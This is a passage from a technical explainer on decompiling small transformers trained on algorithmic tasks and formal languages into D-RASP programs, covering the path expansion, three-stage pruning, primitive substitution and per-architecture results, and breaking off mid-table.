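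The replacement works if the divisor hardly varies, or if the model's answers don't depend on how it varies. Each model has to be tested to see whether either condition holds. Huang and colleagues are encouraged by a 2025 result from Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to work with linearised layer norm and found little loss in performance. The test Huang and colleagues use is harder to pass, because they adjust the normalisation constants but leave the model's attention and feed-forward weights unchanged.

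### One variable for every path

Before the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E\,\mathrm{token}(i) + P\,\mathrm{pos}(i)$. The columns of $E$ are the vectors for the tokens and the columns of $P$ the vectors for the positions. An attention score is a product of two such sums, one for the query and one for the key, and multiplying it out gives four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{token}(i)^{\top} (E^{\top} Q^{\top} K E)\, \mathrm{token}(s) + \mathrm{token}(i)^{\top} (E^{\top} Q^{\top} K P)\, \mathrm{pos}(s) \\
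{}+{} &\mathrm{pos}(i)^{\top} (P^{\top} Q^{\top} K E)\, \mathrm{token}(s) + \mathrm{pos}(i)^{\top} (P^{\top} Q^{\top} K P)\, \mathrm{pos}(s).
\end{aligned}$$

Each term becomes one *select*, with the bracketed product as its matrix. A head in the first layer therefore needs four selectors.

A model of width 1 is small enough to check by hand. Let the vectors for a and b be the numbers 1 and 2, let the vectors for positions 1 and 2 be 0.1 and 0.3, and let $Q = K = 1$. On the string ab, b's attention score for a is $(2 + 0.3)(1 + 0.1) = 2.53$. The four selectors contribute 2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.03, which also add up to 2.53.

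The head then applies its weights to both starting variables. One *aggregate* averages token, which gives the weighted share of each symbol so far. Another averages pos, which gives the weighted share of each position. The head's original output is the first average multiplied by $VE$ plus the second multiplied by $VP$. The feed-forward block becomes an *element_wise_op* that takes token, pos and the two averages from every head, and returns a vector of the model's width.

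Later layers repeat this with more variables to start from. Each variable corresponds to a path through the model, made up of a starting point (token, pos or the output of a feed-forward block) and the list of heads the information has passed through. In a model with two layers of one head each, token alone leads to four variables: token itself, its average under the first head, its average under the second head, and its average under both in turn.

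Huang and colleagues proved that the result is exact for any GPT-2-style transformer whose layer norm is linear. The residual stream after layer $\ell$ is always a sum over paths,

$$y_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_{(x,p)} \Big( \prod_{(l,h) \in p} V_{l,h} \Big)\, T_x\, v_{x,p}(i),$$

where $x$ is the starting point, $p$ is the list of heads, and $T_x$ is $E$ for token, $P$ for pos and the identity matrix for a feed-forward output. The proof goes layer by layer. If the residual stream is a sum of this kind, each attention score is again a product of two sums, so it breaks up into one selector for every pair of variables. A weighted average of a sum is the sum of the weighted averages, so the head's output breaks up too. After the last layer, one *project* per variable produces the model's scores.

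The model's width doesn't affect the number of lines in the program. In D-RASP, multiplying the weight matrices sums over the dimensions of the residual stream and leaves tables whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions. The published programs for Binary Majority and Most Frequent have the same structure, although one model was 16 dimensions wide and the other 256. Translations into formal logic, such as the one by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, need separate formulas for each dimension, and a single dimension usually has no clear meaning.

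### A complete translation, before and after pruning

For a model with one layer and one head, Huang and colleagues give this program, leaving out the matrices:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
logits1 = project(token)
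logits2 = project(pos)
logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

If the model's task is Most Frequent, pruning can reduce all this to three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits3 = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits3)
```

The rewrite removes all four selectors, so attention is uniform. It also removes the average of the positions, the feed-forward block, and every contribution to the output except one. On BOS o b r o SEP, the variable a1 at the last position is 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for BOS, b, r and SEP. The remaining matrix multiplies the shares of ordinary letters by 10,000 and those of the markers BOS and SEP by zero. The scores are about 3,333 for o, 1,667 each for b and r, and 0 for BOS and SEP, so the program outputs o. Zeroing the markers matters on strings with a single letter,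 where BOS, the letter and SEP would otherwise tie at one third each.

The trained model behind the published three-line program had four heads, so its full translation was longer than the thirteen lines above.

### How depth and head count affect the length of the translation

Suppose that a program has $v$ variables before a layer with $H$ heads. Each head needs $v^2$ selectors, one for every pair of query and key variables, and $v$ aggregates. After the heads there are $v(1+H)$ variables, since every old variable stays and each head adds an averaged copy of it. For pruning, Huang and colleagues also split each feed-forward block into one function per input, which doubles the number again. Starting from token and pos, a model with $L$ layers ends up with

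$$2\,\big(2(1+H)\big)^{L}$$

variables. The program finishes with one *project* for each of them, a line for the constant term and a line for the prediction.

| Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Variables | Lines | Lines if feed-forward blocks stay whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4 | 4 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 72 | 440 | 150 |
| 4 × 1 | 4 | 512 | 18,500 | 773 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 | 331,700 |

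Huang and colleagues report the figures of 56 and 16,201,616 lines. The other numbers in the table come from arithmetic based on their published counting code.

A model with four layers of one head each translates into a program 330 times as long as that of a model with all four heads in one layer. For a one-layer model, the program has $12H + 8$ lines, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, so its length grows linearly with $H$. A one-layer model would need about 1.35 million heads to produce a program as long as that of a model with four layers of four heads. Each further layer multiplies the length by roughly $(2(1+H))^2$, which is 16 with one head per layer and 100 with four. This is because a head in a later layer can compare any earlier result with any other, so the selectors multiply with each layer, and those in the last layer soon outnumber all the other lines.

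In the training experiments, the effect of an extra layer was hard to separate from the effect of its extra weights. The line count avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on width. But it doesn't depend on the values of the weights either, so a model with random weights translates into a program of the same length as a trained one. The count therefore measures how many routes the architecture contains, and a trained model may use very few of them. Huang and colleagues report that a one-by-four and a four-by-four model trained on Most Frequent shrink to equivalent three-line programs.

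### Pruning in three stages

Huang and colleagues prune in three stages, describing what is left in finer detail at each stage. They never write out the full program, because its sixteen million lines would be too many to test one at a time.

The first stage works on connections between whole components. These run from the token and position embeddings, the heads and the feed-forward blocks to each head's query, key and value inputs, the feed-forward blocks and the output layer. The four-by-four model has 532 such connections (arithmetic), and removing one removes every path that runs through it.

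To remove a connection, the method replaces the signal with a constant vector $a^*$, chosen by training to do as little damage as possible. A constant carries no information about the input. Each connection $e$ also has a gate $\theta_e$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. Training adjusts all the gates and constants together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,\,\alpha}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( M(X) \,\big\|\, M^{a^*,\alpha}(X) \big) \Big] + \lambda \sum_{e} \theta_e.$$

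$M(X)$ denotes the original model's predicted probabilities on input $X$, and $M^{a^*,\alpha}(X)$ denotes the pruned model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and is zero when they agree. For each connection, $\alpha$ is a random draw that depends on that connection's gate. A draw of 1 lets the original signal through, a draw of 0 substitutes the constant, and an occasional value in between mixes the two. The optimiser uses these intermediate values to determine which way to move the gate. The second term is the expected number of connections, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping each one. A run ends once every gate has stayed outside the range from about 0.27 to 0.73 for 1,000 steps, or after 5,000 steps at most.

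The first term compares the pruned model with the original model, not with the correct answers. A connection that causes mistakes is therefore worth keeping if the original model makes those mistakes.

The second stage prunes individual paths. Suppose the first stage leaves a two-layer model whose output depends only on the second layer's head, and this head takes its values from the first layer's head and the first feed-forward block. The connection from the second layer's head to the output now becomes two paths, one for each source, and the gates can keep one and drop the other.

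Huang and colleagues usually split feed-forward blocks at this point as well. Unlike the division of attention into paths, splitting a block isn't always exact. Take a block that outputs 1 if the current symbol is a and the previous symbol is b, and 0 otherwise. If it were a sum $f + g$ of one function per condition, then

$$\big(f(1) + g(1)\big) + \big(f(0) + g(0)\big) = \big(f(1) + g(0)\big) + \big(f(0) + g(1)\big),$$

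but the left side should be 1 and the right side 0. In practice, they train the new single-input functions to reproduce the model's outputs, and leave the blocks whole in models where that fails. Of the feed-forward operations in their published programs, 88% have a single path as input.

In the third stage, the method multiplies out the attention scores, as in the translation, and gives every *select* its own gate. A head whose queries and keys each have two remaining sources has four products to test. The method removes a product by setting it to zero. Replacing the key with a constant instead would add the same amount to every position's score, which the softmax would cancel. Replacing the query with a constant would leave a score that still depends on the key, so the method also adds and tests key-only selectors.

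Each stage has its own $\lambda$, and in *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues try many values for each. They keep the runs that no other run beats on both size and accuracy, and continue from a selection of these in the next stage. If the best first-stage run agrees with the original model on fewer than 70% of inputs, they stop. Otherwise they get a range of programs for the same model, from long and accurate to short and less accurate. They also provide an online browser where readers can step through these programs.

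### Replacing learned parts with named ones

A pruned program may be only a few lines long, but each line still contains a learned matrix or function. The last step is to try replacing these with primitives, simple operations from a small hand-written library.

| Primitive | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `k==q` | *select* | favours keys equal to the query |
| `k==q-1` | *select* | favours the key one step before the query |
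| `k==BOS` (also SEP, EOS) | *select* | favours one of the markers |
| `k is last`, `k is first` | *select* | gives scores that rise or fall steadily along the order of the keys |
| uniform selection | *select*, *project* | gives every option the same score |
| no-op | *element_wise_op* | leaves the vector unchanged |
| sharpen | *element_wise_op* | raises each share to a power and rescales, so 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31 for a power of 2 |
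| harden | *element_wise_op* | puts 1 in the largest entry and 0 in the others |
| Cartesian product | *element_wise_op* | combines several inputs into one table with an entry for every combination |

For a feed-forward block, Huang and colleagues run the model and collect 20,000 pairs of inputs $x$ and outputs $v$. For each candidate function $f$, they find the matrix $C$ that minimises the squared error between $C f(x)$ and $v$. This matrix is merged into whatever comes next in the program. They then run the model with $C f(x)$ in place of the block and measure how often its predictions stay the same. If the no-op preserves more than 92% of predictions, they use it. Otherwise they use the best primitive, provided that it preserves at least 90%. If none does, a person has to interpret the block from samples of its inputs and outputs.

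Depth makes this step harder in a way that head count doesn't, because a path can contain more than one block only if the model has more than one layer. If the first block on a path has no matching primitive, the method can't look for matches for the later blocks, because their inputs are no longer in readable form. It can then only treat the whole chain as a single unexplained function. That gives a correct account only if the heads in between attend to one position at a time, since applying a function to an average generally gives a different result from averaging the function's outputs.

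For the matrices in *select* and *project*, Huang and colleagues accept the first primitive that preserves at least 95% of the match accuracy after pruning. They push the entries of the remaining matrices towards zero and then towards whole numbers to make the patterns easier to see. This optimisation uses the error on the original task instead of the distance from the original model, so the program could in principle outperform the model it describes. Requiring a minimum match accuracy keeps any such difference between them small.

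Primitives replaced 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. Most lines therefore still contain a learned table or function, and the number of lines is a poor guide to how complicated these are. The program for Sort is five lines long, but its one *select* uses a learned table with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers.

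### When a decompilation succeeds

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if at least one pruned program has a match accuracy of 90% or more, and they report the shortest such program. They say they chose the threshold by common sense. The test inputs are random strings of up to 150 symbols, three times the maximum length in training. A program therefore has to reproduce the model's outputs, including its mistakes, on inputs much longer than those in training. Nearly all the models that are successfully decompiled generalise to longer inputs.

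The 90% threshold is much stricter for some tasks than for others. Match accuracy, like task accuracy, counts an input only if every scored token agrees, so on a copying task with a hundred scored tokens, a program must match the model on all hundred for 90% of inputs. Binary Majority has only one scored token, and a program that always answered 1 would match a perfect model on half of a balanced set of inputs.

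Choosing the shortest acceptable program also favours programs close to the acceptance threshold. Such a program can omit something the model does on one input in twenty and still pass, so a short program is good evidence of the model's main method but weaker evidence that the model does nothing else. Repeated pruning runs on one model usually agree on the main connections, which makes it less likely that the algorithm recovered depends on the choice of run.

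Inserting primitives can reduce match accuracy further. For two-layer models, match accuracy fell from 92% to 80% in a program for Binary Majority Interleave and from 94% to 86% in one for Count. These drops are exceptions, as the average across all decompilable models was 93% after each of the first two pruning stages, 95% after the third, and still 95% after inserting primitives.

### Programs and circuits

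The pruning stages borrow heavily from circuit discovery, the usual way to find which parts of a transformer produce a behaviour. It treats the model as a graph of components and looks for a small subgraph that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Huang and colleagues argue that such circuits typically hold only for one input length or one sentence template, because their connections run between fixed positions. In Unique Copy, the token to be copied next can be anywhere in the input, so a circuit with fixed positions would need a connection from every position to the output, and most of these would be redundant for any one string. The D-RASP program does the same retrieval with one *select* and one *aggregate* for strings of any length.

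The contrast is less sharp for circuits whose nodes are whole heads and blocks, since a connection between two heads isn't specific to any position. The first pruning stage produces a circuit of this kind. The circuit can be used at every length partly because Huang and colleagues use the same constant at all positions when they remove a connection, and each gate applies to the whole string. They report that the technique they adapted, from Li and Janson (2024), learns a separate constant for each position.

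Besides independence from length, the later stages add detail that a circuit lacks. A circuit may show that the first head feeds the second, but a person still has to work out what passes between them and what the second head does with it. A D-RASP program specifies both, and it separates paths that a circuit merges, because a single head in a circuit can carry dozens of D-RASP variables.

### Where the method applies

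The translation covers GPT-2-style models with absolute position encodings and those with no position encodings, whose programs never use pos. Huang and colleagues chose this architecture because the theory of length generalisation is most complete for it. Many newer language models use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. The expansion into four selectors would need a new form for these models.

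A program that uses pos also has the model's maximum length, because pos has only $T$ entries. Replacing the learned table of position scores with a primitive such as `k==q-1`, which also applies beyond position $T$, turns a description of one finite model into an algorithm for strings of any length. This extension is an interpretation that no test on the original model can confirm, because the model has no vectors for later positions.

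Each model in the study learned a single task. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably can't be rewritten as a short RASP program, though it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. Induction heads, which other researchers have found in real language models, are a plausible example. To extract such a subprogram, one would first have to separate it from everything else the model computes, and the method has no step for that.

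## Programs extracted from models with different numbers of layers and heads

Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers, one, two or four heads per layer, and widths of 16, 64 or 256. They trained each with two learning rates, and with and without dropout, which randomly zeroes some activations, for a total of 108 combinations per task. For each task they kept the model that generalised best to longer inputs. For many tasks they also kept one or two models with other architectures, some because they generalised as well and some because they didn't.

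For each of eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised. The exceptions were Repeat Copy, Parity and binary addition, the same three kinds of task for which Zhou and colleagues had found no simple program. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, the best models for these tasks scored 0% on Repeat Copy, 63% on Parity, where guessing gives about 50%, and 0% on binary addition. All three models had four layers, so adding layers, at least up to four, was not enough to make models generalise on these tasks.

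The table lists the finished models for the other eight tasks, with task accuracy in per cent on the two ranges of longer inputs.

| Task | Layers × heads per layer | Width | Learning rate | Dropout | Lengths 51–100 | Lengths 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Frequent | 1 × 4 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| Most Frequent | 4 × 4 | 256 | 0.001 | 0 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Binary Majority | 1 × 1 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
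| Binary Majority | 2 × 2 | 16 | 0.001 | 0 | 99.6 | 91.7 |
| Sort | 1 × 1 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Sort | 1 × 4 | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 94.8 |
| Count | 1 × 4 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Count | 2 × 4 | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Binary Majority Interleave | 2 × 2 | 64 | 0.0001 | 0 | 74.0 | 19.5 |
| Binary Majority Interleave | 4 × 1 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
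| Unique Copy | 2 × 1 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Unique Copy | 4 × 4 | 256 | 0.0001 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Unique Reverse | 2 × 1 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Unique Reverse | 2 × 4 | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 0 |
| Unique Reverse | 4 × 1 | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Unique Bigram Copy | 2 × 4 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Unique Bigram Copy | 4 × 2 | 64 | 0.001 | 0 | 46.7 | 0 |

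Decompilation succeeded for every model that scored above 90% on the longest strings and failed for all the others. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that decompilability follows length generalisation much more closely than it follows architecture.

### Tasks on which every architecture worked

The two Most Frequent models have 4 and 16 heads in total, and both reduce to the same three-line program. In each model, the program uses only one head, which takes the uniform average. Each head has 64 dimensions, enough to hold the shares of all 26 letters, so the histogram did not need to be split between heads.

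The smaller Binary Majority model gives an equivalent program with two symbols instead of 26. The two-layer model could also be decompiled, but it was less accurate on the longest strings (91.7% versus 100%). The cause could be its extra layer and heads, the lack of dropout, or chance.

The sorting program comes from the model with a single head. Leaving out the final softmax, it has four lines:

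```
s1     = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)
a1     = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits = project(new_a1)
```

The learned table $A$ gives the highest scores to numbers slightly above the current one. For the input BOS 10 15 4 9 SEP, the first output is 4 because the separator's row in the table favours the smallest number. At 4, most of the attention goes to 9, the next number up, and at 9 it goes to 10. At 15, no larger number is left and the smaller numbers all score about the same, so attention spreads across the list. The feed-forward block then selects the number that clearly dominates the attention-weighted average, or EOS if none does.

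The scores in $A$ fall as the gap above the current number grows, so short lists may be harder for this method. In a list of five numbers drawn from 150, the next number up is about 25 away on average, whereas in a list of 120 it is usually one or two away. This may explain why the model sorted only 97.8% of lists within the training range correctly, but 100% of longer ones.

Sorting this way takes one attention step, as the theory suggested. The four-head model, trained with a lower learning rate, also generalised and could also be decompiled, though with 94.8% accuracy.

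### Counting and interleaved majority

One layer is enough for Count, although the one-layer model in the table scored 0% on the longest inputs and the two-layer model scored 99.3%. Huang and colleagues also decompiled another one-layer, four-head model that does generalise. It has the same width and dropout as the failed model and differs only in its learning rate, which is the same as the successful two-layer model's. Only one of ten training runs with the generalising one-layer model's settings generalised.

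Both Count programs add one with a learned lookup table, which needs no attention. They need attention only at the start and the end of the answer.

The one-layer program uses two heads in parallel. At the separator, both attend to the smaller of the two input numbers, where counting should start. At later positions, they attend to the larger one, where counting should stop. One head's result goes straight to the output and supplies the first number. The other head's result goes through the feed-forward block, which triggers EOS when the input contains no number larger than the current one.

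The two-layer program also uses two heads, but has one in each layer. The first-layer head retrieves the starting number. The second-layer head compares the current token with what the first layer has stored at earlier positions, and this comparison controls when the answer ends. Both models work on inputs up to three times the training length.

For interleaved majority, the four-layer model with one head per layer generalised, while a two-layer model with two heads per layer scored 19.5%. However, the program extracted from the four-layer model uses only the first layer. That layer's single head attends to every third position. At the separator, it averages the bits of the first string, and after each answer it moves on to the next string. The feed-forward block uses this average to select the more common bit.

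The same head also determines when the model stops. With three strings of $n$ bits each, the first string occupies positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the separator is at position $3n+1$, which belongs to the same series. After the third answer, the head attends to that series again and gives the separator a large share of its attention, which makes the block output EOS. At the separator itself, a second selector keeps attention on the ordinary bits, so the model doesn't output EOS before the first answer.

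A two-layer model with two heads per layer and a width of only 16 could also be decompiled, but its program has about twenty lines, compared with seven for the four-layer model. It combines averages from three heads, two in the first layer and one in the second, with several corrections to the output scores. The second-layer head reads only the original tokens and positions, so it does not need to come after the other two. Before pruning, the four-layer architecture has a much longer translation, so the size of the full translation is a poor guide to how simple the learned algorithm is.

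### Copying forwards and backwards

The Unique Copy program is an induction head. It needs two attention steps, and the model has exactly two layers with one head each:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1)), v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q)), v=token)
```

The first line stores each token's left neighbour, and the second uses these records to find and retrieve the next token.

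Two further rules handle the ends of a string such as BOS 14 23 6 9 SEP. At the separator, the program finds the position whose left neighbour is BOS, which holds the first token, 14. After the final 9, the matching position is the separator, since its left neighbour is also 9. The output table gives no score to markers retrieved this way, so the program outputs EOS because of a small constant preference for it.

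To copy backwards, the model reverses the roles in the second step, finding an earlier copy of the current token and retrieving the stored neighbour instead of the token itself. If the output so far is 9 6, the 6 in the input has 23 stored with it, which is the correct next token. But the 6 the model has just written has 9 as its left neighbour, and retrieving that would make the model write 9 again. The programs avoid this by also attending to SEP when they store the neighbours of tokens in the answer. In the program from the two-layer model, SEP completely replaces the ordinary neighbour.

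Three reversed-copy models allow a closer comparison of architectures than the other tasks do. The most closely matched pair in the results is a two-layer, four-head model and a four-layer, one-head model with the same width, learning rate and dropout. The first scored 0% on the longest strings and the second scored 99.6%. However, they differ in both depth and head count, and the second also has twice as many weights in its layers and 256 dimensions per head instead of 64.

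The extracted program rules out too few attention layers as the reason the two-layer model failed. The four-layer model uses attention only in its first and third layers, followed by the feed-forward block in its fourth, so it needs just two successive attention steps, which the failed two-layer model also had. Narrow heads don't explain the failure either, because the third model copied backwards successfully with two layers and a single 64-dimensional head in each. The remaining possibilities are that extra layers made a good solution easier to find, that extra heads made it harder to find, or that the failed run was unlucky.

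The other copying results don't settle which of these is right. On Unique Copy, the failed model had more layers and more heads than the successful one, was wider, and used a different learning rate and no dropout. On Unique Bigram Copy, the model with four heads per layer generalised and the one with two did not, which goes against the idea that extra heads are harmful, but these two models also differed in depth, width and dropout.

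All six models in the table with one head per layer generalised, compared with six of the eleven that had more. Generalisation was also more common with dropout, occurring in ten of the twelve models trained with it and two of the five trained without it. With only seventeen models, all hand-picked, it isn't possible to separate the effect of head count from that of dropout.

### How much of each model the programs use

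Each program shows which attention operations depend on earlier ones. The next table counts only attention steps that must happen in sequence, so two heads that work independently count as one step, even if they are in different layers.

| Task | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Heads in the program | Attention steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Frequent | 1 × 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Most Frequent | 4 × 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
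| Binary Majority | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count | 1 × 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Count | 2 × 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Binary Majority Interleave (width 16) | 2 × 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Binary Majority Interleave | 4 × 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique Copy | 2 × 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unique Reverse | 2 × 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unique Reverse | 4 × 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unique Bigram Copy | 2 × 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

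No program uses more than two attention steps, even those from models with four layers. Except for the one from the two-layer Count model, each program also uses the fewest steps expected from the theory in earlier sections. The parts of a model that its program leaves out may still affect a few answers, because the threshold for match accuracy is 90%.

Every failed model has at least as many layers, and at least as many heads per layer, as a program in the table that solves the same task. The four-layer, four-head model that scored 0% on Unique Copy could have used a two-step induction head and left the rest of its layers and heads unused. The failed one-layer Count model has the same architecture as a successful one. Most of the failures on these eight tasks therefore seem to come from what the models learned in training, not from a shortage of layers or heads.

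Even with a fixed architecture, a model can learn different programs for the same task. On Unique Bigram Copy, where the model has to match the last two tokens, Huang and colleagues extracted one program after 3,300 training steps and another from the same model at the end of training. In both programs, two heads in the first layer store the previous token and the token two places back. At step 3,300, a head in the second layer then adds two separate scores, one for matching the current token and one for matching the token before it, so only a position that matches both gets the full score.

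By the end of training, the feed-forward block in the first layer combines the current token and the two before it into a single code, with a separate entry for every possible triple. The second layer compares these codes. The block's function can no longer be split into a separate part for each input, and the program's match accuracy is 91%, compared with 99% for the earlier program. The model's accuracy on the longest strings hardly changed (99.8% and 99.7%), so its internal method kept changing after its performance had levelled off.

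### Brackets and other formal languages

Huang and colleagues also trained models on 17 formal languages. These models read only valid strings and mark which symbols could come next at every position. Models generalised to longer strings on 14 languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those.

One of the nine consists of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with a for opening and b for closing. The model has one layer and two heads, and the program uses one head and one attention step. It averages over all the tokens so far and passes the shares of BOS, a and b to the feed-forward block.

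The shares determine the nesting depth because BOS occurs exactly once. After aaaa, the shares of BOS, a and b are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The difference between the shares of a and b is four times the share of BOS, so four brackets are open. The block's scores are about −9.6 for a, 6.2 for b and −9.1 for EOS. A positive score means that the symbol may come next, so the program correctly permits only a closing bracket. In general, it permits an opening bracket when fewer than four are open, a closing bracket when at least one is open, and EOS when none is.

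Full recognition of balanced brackets takes two levels of counting, but here every input is valid so far, so one level is enough.

The model for nesting up to depth twelve has four layers and two heads per layer, but its program uses only the two heads of the first layer. This program is more complicated than the one for depth four, partly because one of its heads gives opening and closing brackets different weights. The one-layer, one-head model for depth two also weights them unequally, a pattern that Wen and colleagues studied in 2023. Its feed-forward block has to undo this distortion, and does so without error on strings of up to 150 symbols. Unequal weights might still cause errors on much longer strings.

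For the language $0^*1^*0^*1^*$, the model uses its two layers as theory predicts. Strings in this language have up to four alternating blocks of 0s and 1s. For each 0, the first layer records how much of the preceding string consists of 1s, and for each 1, how much consists of 0s. The second layer averages these records. At a 1, it can therefore detect that some earlier 0 already had a 1 before it, which means the string is in its last block and another 0 is impossible. The task closely resembles predicting the next symbol in $L_4$, where two layers succeeded and one layer failed in the experiment by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang.

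Three of the nine successes give little evidence about attention, because their programs have no attention step. In $aa^*bb^*cc^*dd^*ee^*$, for example, the current letter alone determines which letters can follow, so a single lookup table is enough. The language of strings of 1s needs only a constant output.

### Does decompilability follow length generalisation?

The best support for the conclusion of Huang and colleagues comes from models saved partway through training, because the architecture stays the same throughout and so can't explain the changes. After 1,400 steps, the two-layer Unique Copy model got 99.9% of strings right in the training range and 81% in the longest range, and it could not yet run with linearised layer norm. The finished model got 99.1% right in the longest range and could be decompiled. The Unique Bigram Copy model likewise got 74% right in the longest range at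 step 2,200, when it could not be decompiled, and 99.8% at step 3,300, when it could. Its five earlier saved versions scored lower on the longest strings, and none could be decompiled.

The agreement between generalisation and decompilability is less impressive among the finished models. Huang and colleagues chose 20 models across the eleven algorithmic tasks, from a grid of nearly 1,200 combinations of task and settings, because they performed well or made a useful contrast. None scored between 64% and 91% on the longest strings, so the sample lacks almost all the borderline cases, which would best test whether the two outcomes are linked. The later runs with ten random seeds include some of these cases, and in one configuration two models decompiled although neither passed the 90% threshold for generalisation.

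Part of the link also comes from how Huang and colleagues measure success. If a model uses a simple method up to length 50 and then fails irregularly, a program must reproduce those failures too. They tested how much this matters on six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but did badly on the longest strings. When they required a match only on strings of up to 50 symbols, three of the six could run with linearised layer norm, and their computation also became much sparser. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero.

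Huang and colleagues write on their project page that models that do not generalise "cannot be decompiled". The result for short strings supports only a narrower claim, since some of these models may have a readable algorithm that works only within the training range. A program expressing that algorithm would not explain why the model fails on longer strings, because it no longer matches the model there.

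Huang and colleagues also tested whether the method had missed simple algorithms because it linearises layer norm. They repeated the first pruning stage with the original layer norm on all the models that had failed. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% match accuracy, so the linear approximation doesn't fully explain the failures. A model that needs many connections could still be described by a short program in some other language.

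The formal languages include five clear exceptions. For each of them, a model scored 100% on the longest strings but failed the layer norm test:

| Language | Layers × heads per layer | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Strings without 000 | 2 × 2 | 16 |
| Brackets nested at most three deep | 1 × 1 | 16 |
| $(aaaa)^*$ | 2 × 1 | 64 |
| $(abab)^*$ | 1 × 1 | 64 |
| $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$ | 1 × 1 | 64 |

Three of the five models have one layer and one head, the smallest architecture in the grid, so a small model is not always readable. The four-layer model for brackets nested twelve deep did decompile, but barely. Its match accuracy was slightly below 90% after the first stage and rose above 90% later.

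For the last language in the table, Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may not have generalised as well as its perfect test score implies. To decide whether a string can end, the model has to find the most recent symbol other than 2 and check that it is a 0. No C-RASP program can do this, and the random test strings may have contained too few hard cases, such as a 0 followed by a very long run of 2s. The failed decompilation would then be consistent with the theory.

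That explanation doesn't work for brackets nested three deep. Models for depths two, four and twelve all decompiled into versions of the same counting method, and changing the limit in the depth-four program from four to three would give a correct program for depth three. The depth-three model has the same number of layers and heads and the same width as the depth-two model, and differs only in its learning rate. Either it uses a different method that also works up to length 150, or it uses the same method in a form that depends on layer norm.

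## Comparing programs extracted from different models

Researchers need a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm before they can tell whether an extra layer or head changed what a model learned. The available tests compare outputs, pruned graphs, program text or the numbers in learned tables, and they can give different results for the same pair of models.

### Outputs, graphs, programs and tables

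Identical outputs are weak evidence that two models share an algorithm, since any two models that solve a task perfectly produce the same outputs. For example, small transformers can learn two different sorting algorithms whose outputs may differ only on lists long enough for one of them to fail.

The pruned graph gives more detail, listing the connections between embeddings, heads, feed-forward blocks and the output that survive pruning. But some of this detail does not affect the algorithm. For example, swapping two heads in a layer, together with all their weights, produces a different graph but leaves every output unchanged.

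A D-RASP program omits these locations. Each line gives an operation and its inputs, but not the layer or head that carries it out. In Most Frequent, the line

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
```

is the same whether the uniform average comes from the second head of a one-layer model or from a head in the third layer of a four-layer model, as long as that head reads the original tokens. Programs can therefore match across architectures even when the graphs have few components in common.

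Two programs can also have the same lines but different learned tables. Huang and colleagues measure this difference with the Pearson correlation between corresponding tables, averaged over all tables and all pairs of models with the same graph. A correlation of 1 means one table is a scaled and shifted copy of the other.

Correlation is a rough guide to whether two tables have the same effect. For example, an attention table might have the row (0, 5) for the query a and (5, 0) for the query b. Adding 20 to b's row gives (25, 20). This doesn't change the attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores for one query, but the correlation between the original and new tables is only 0.24. Multiplying a table by ten keeps the correlation at 1 but makes attention much sharper, which can determine whether a head still works on long strings.

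### Ten training runs for each task

Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight tasks on which some model had generalised. The ten models for each task differed only in their random seed. The table shows the number of distinct graphs and programs among the models that were successfully decompiled.

| Task | Layers × heads per layer | Width | Decompiled | Generalised | Graphs | Programs | Correlation |
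|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Frequent | 1 × 4 | 256 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 | – |
| Binary Majority | 1 × 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
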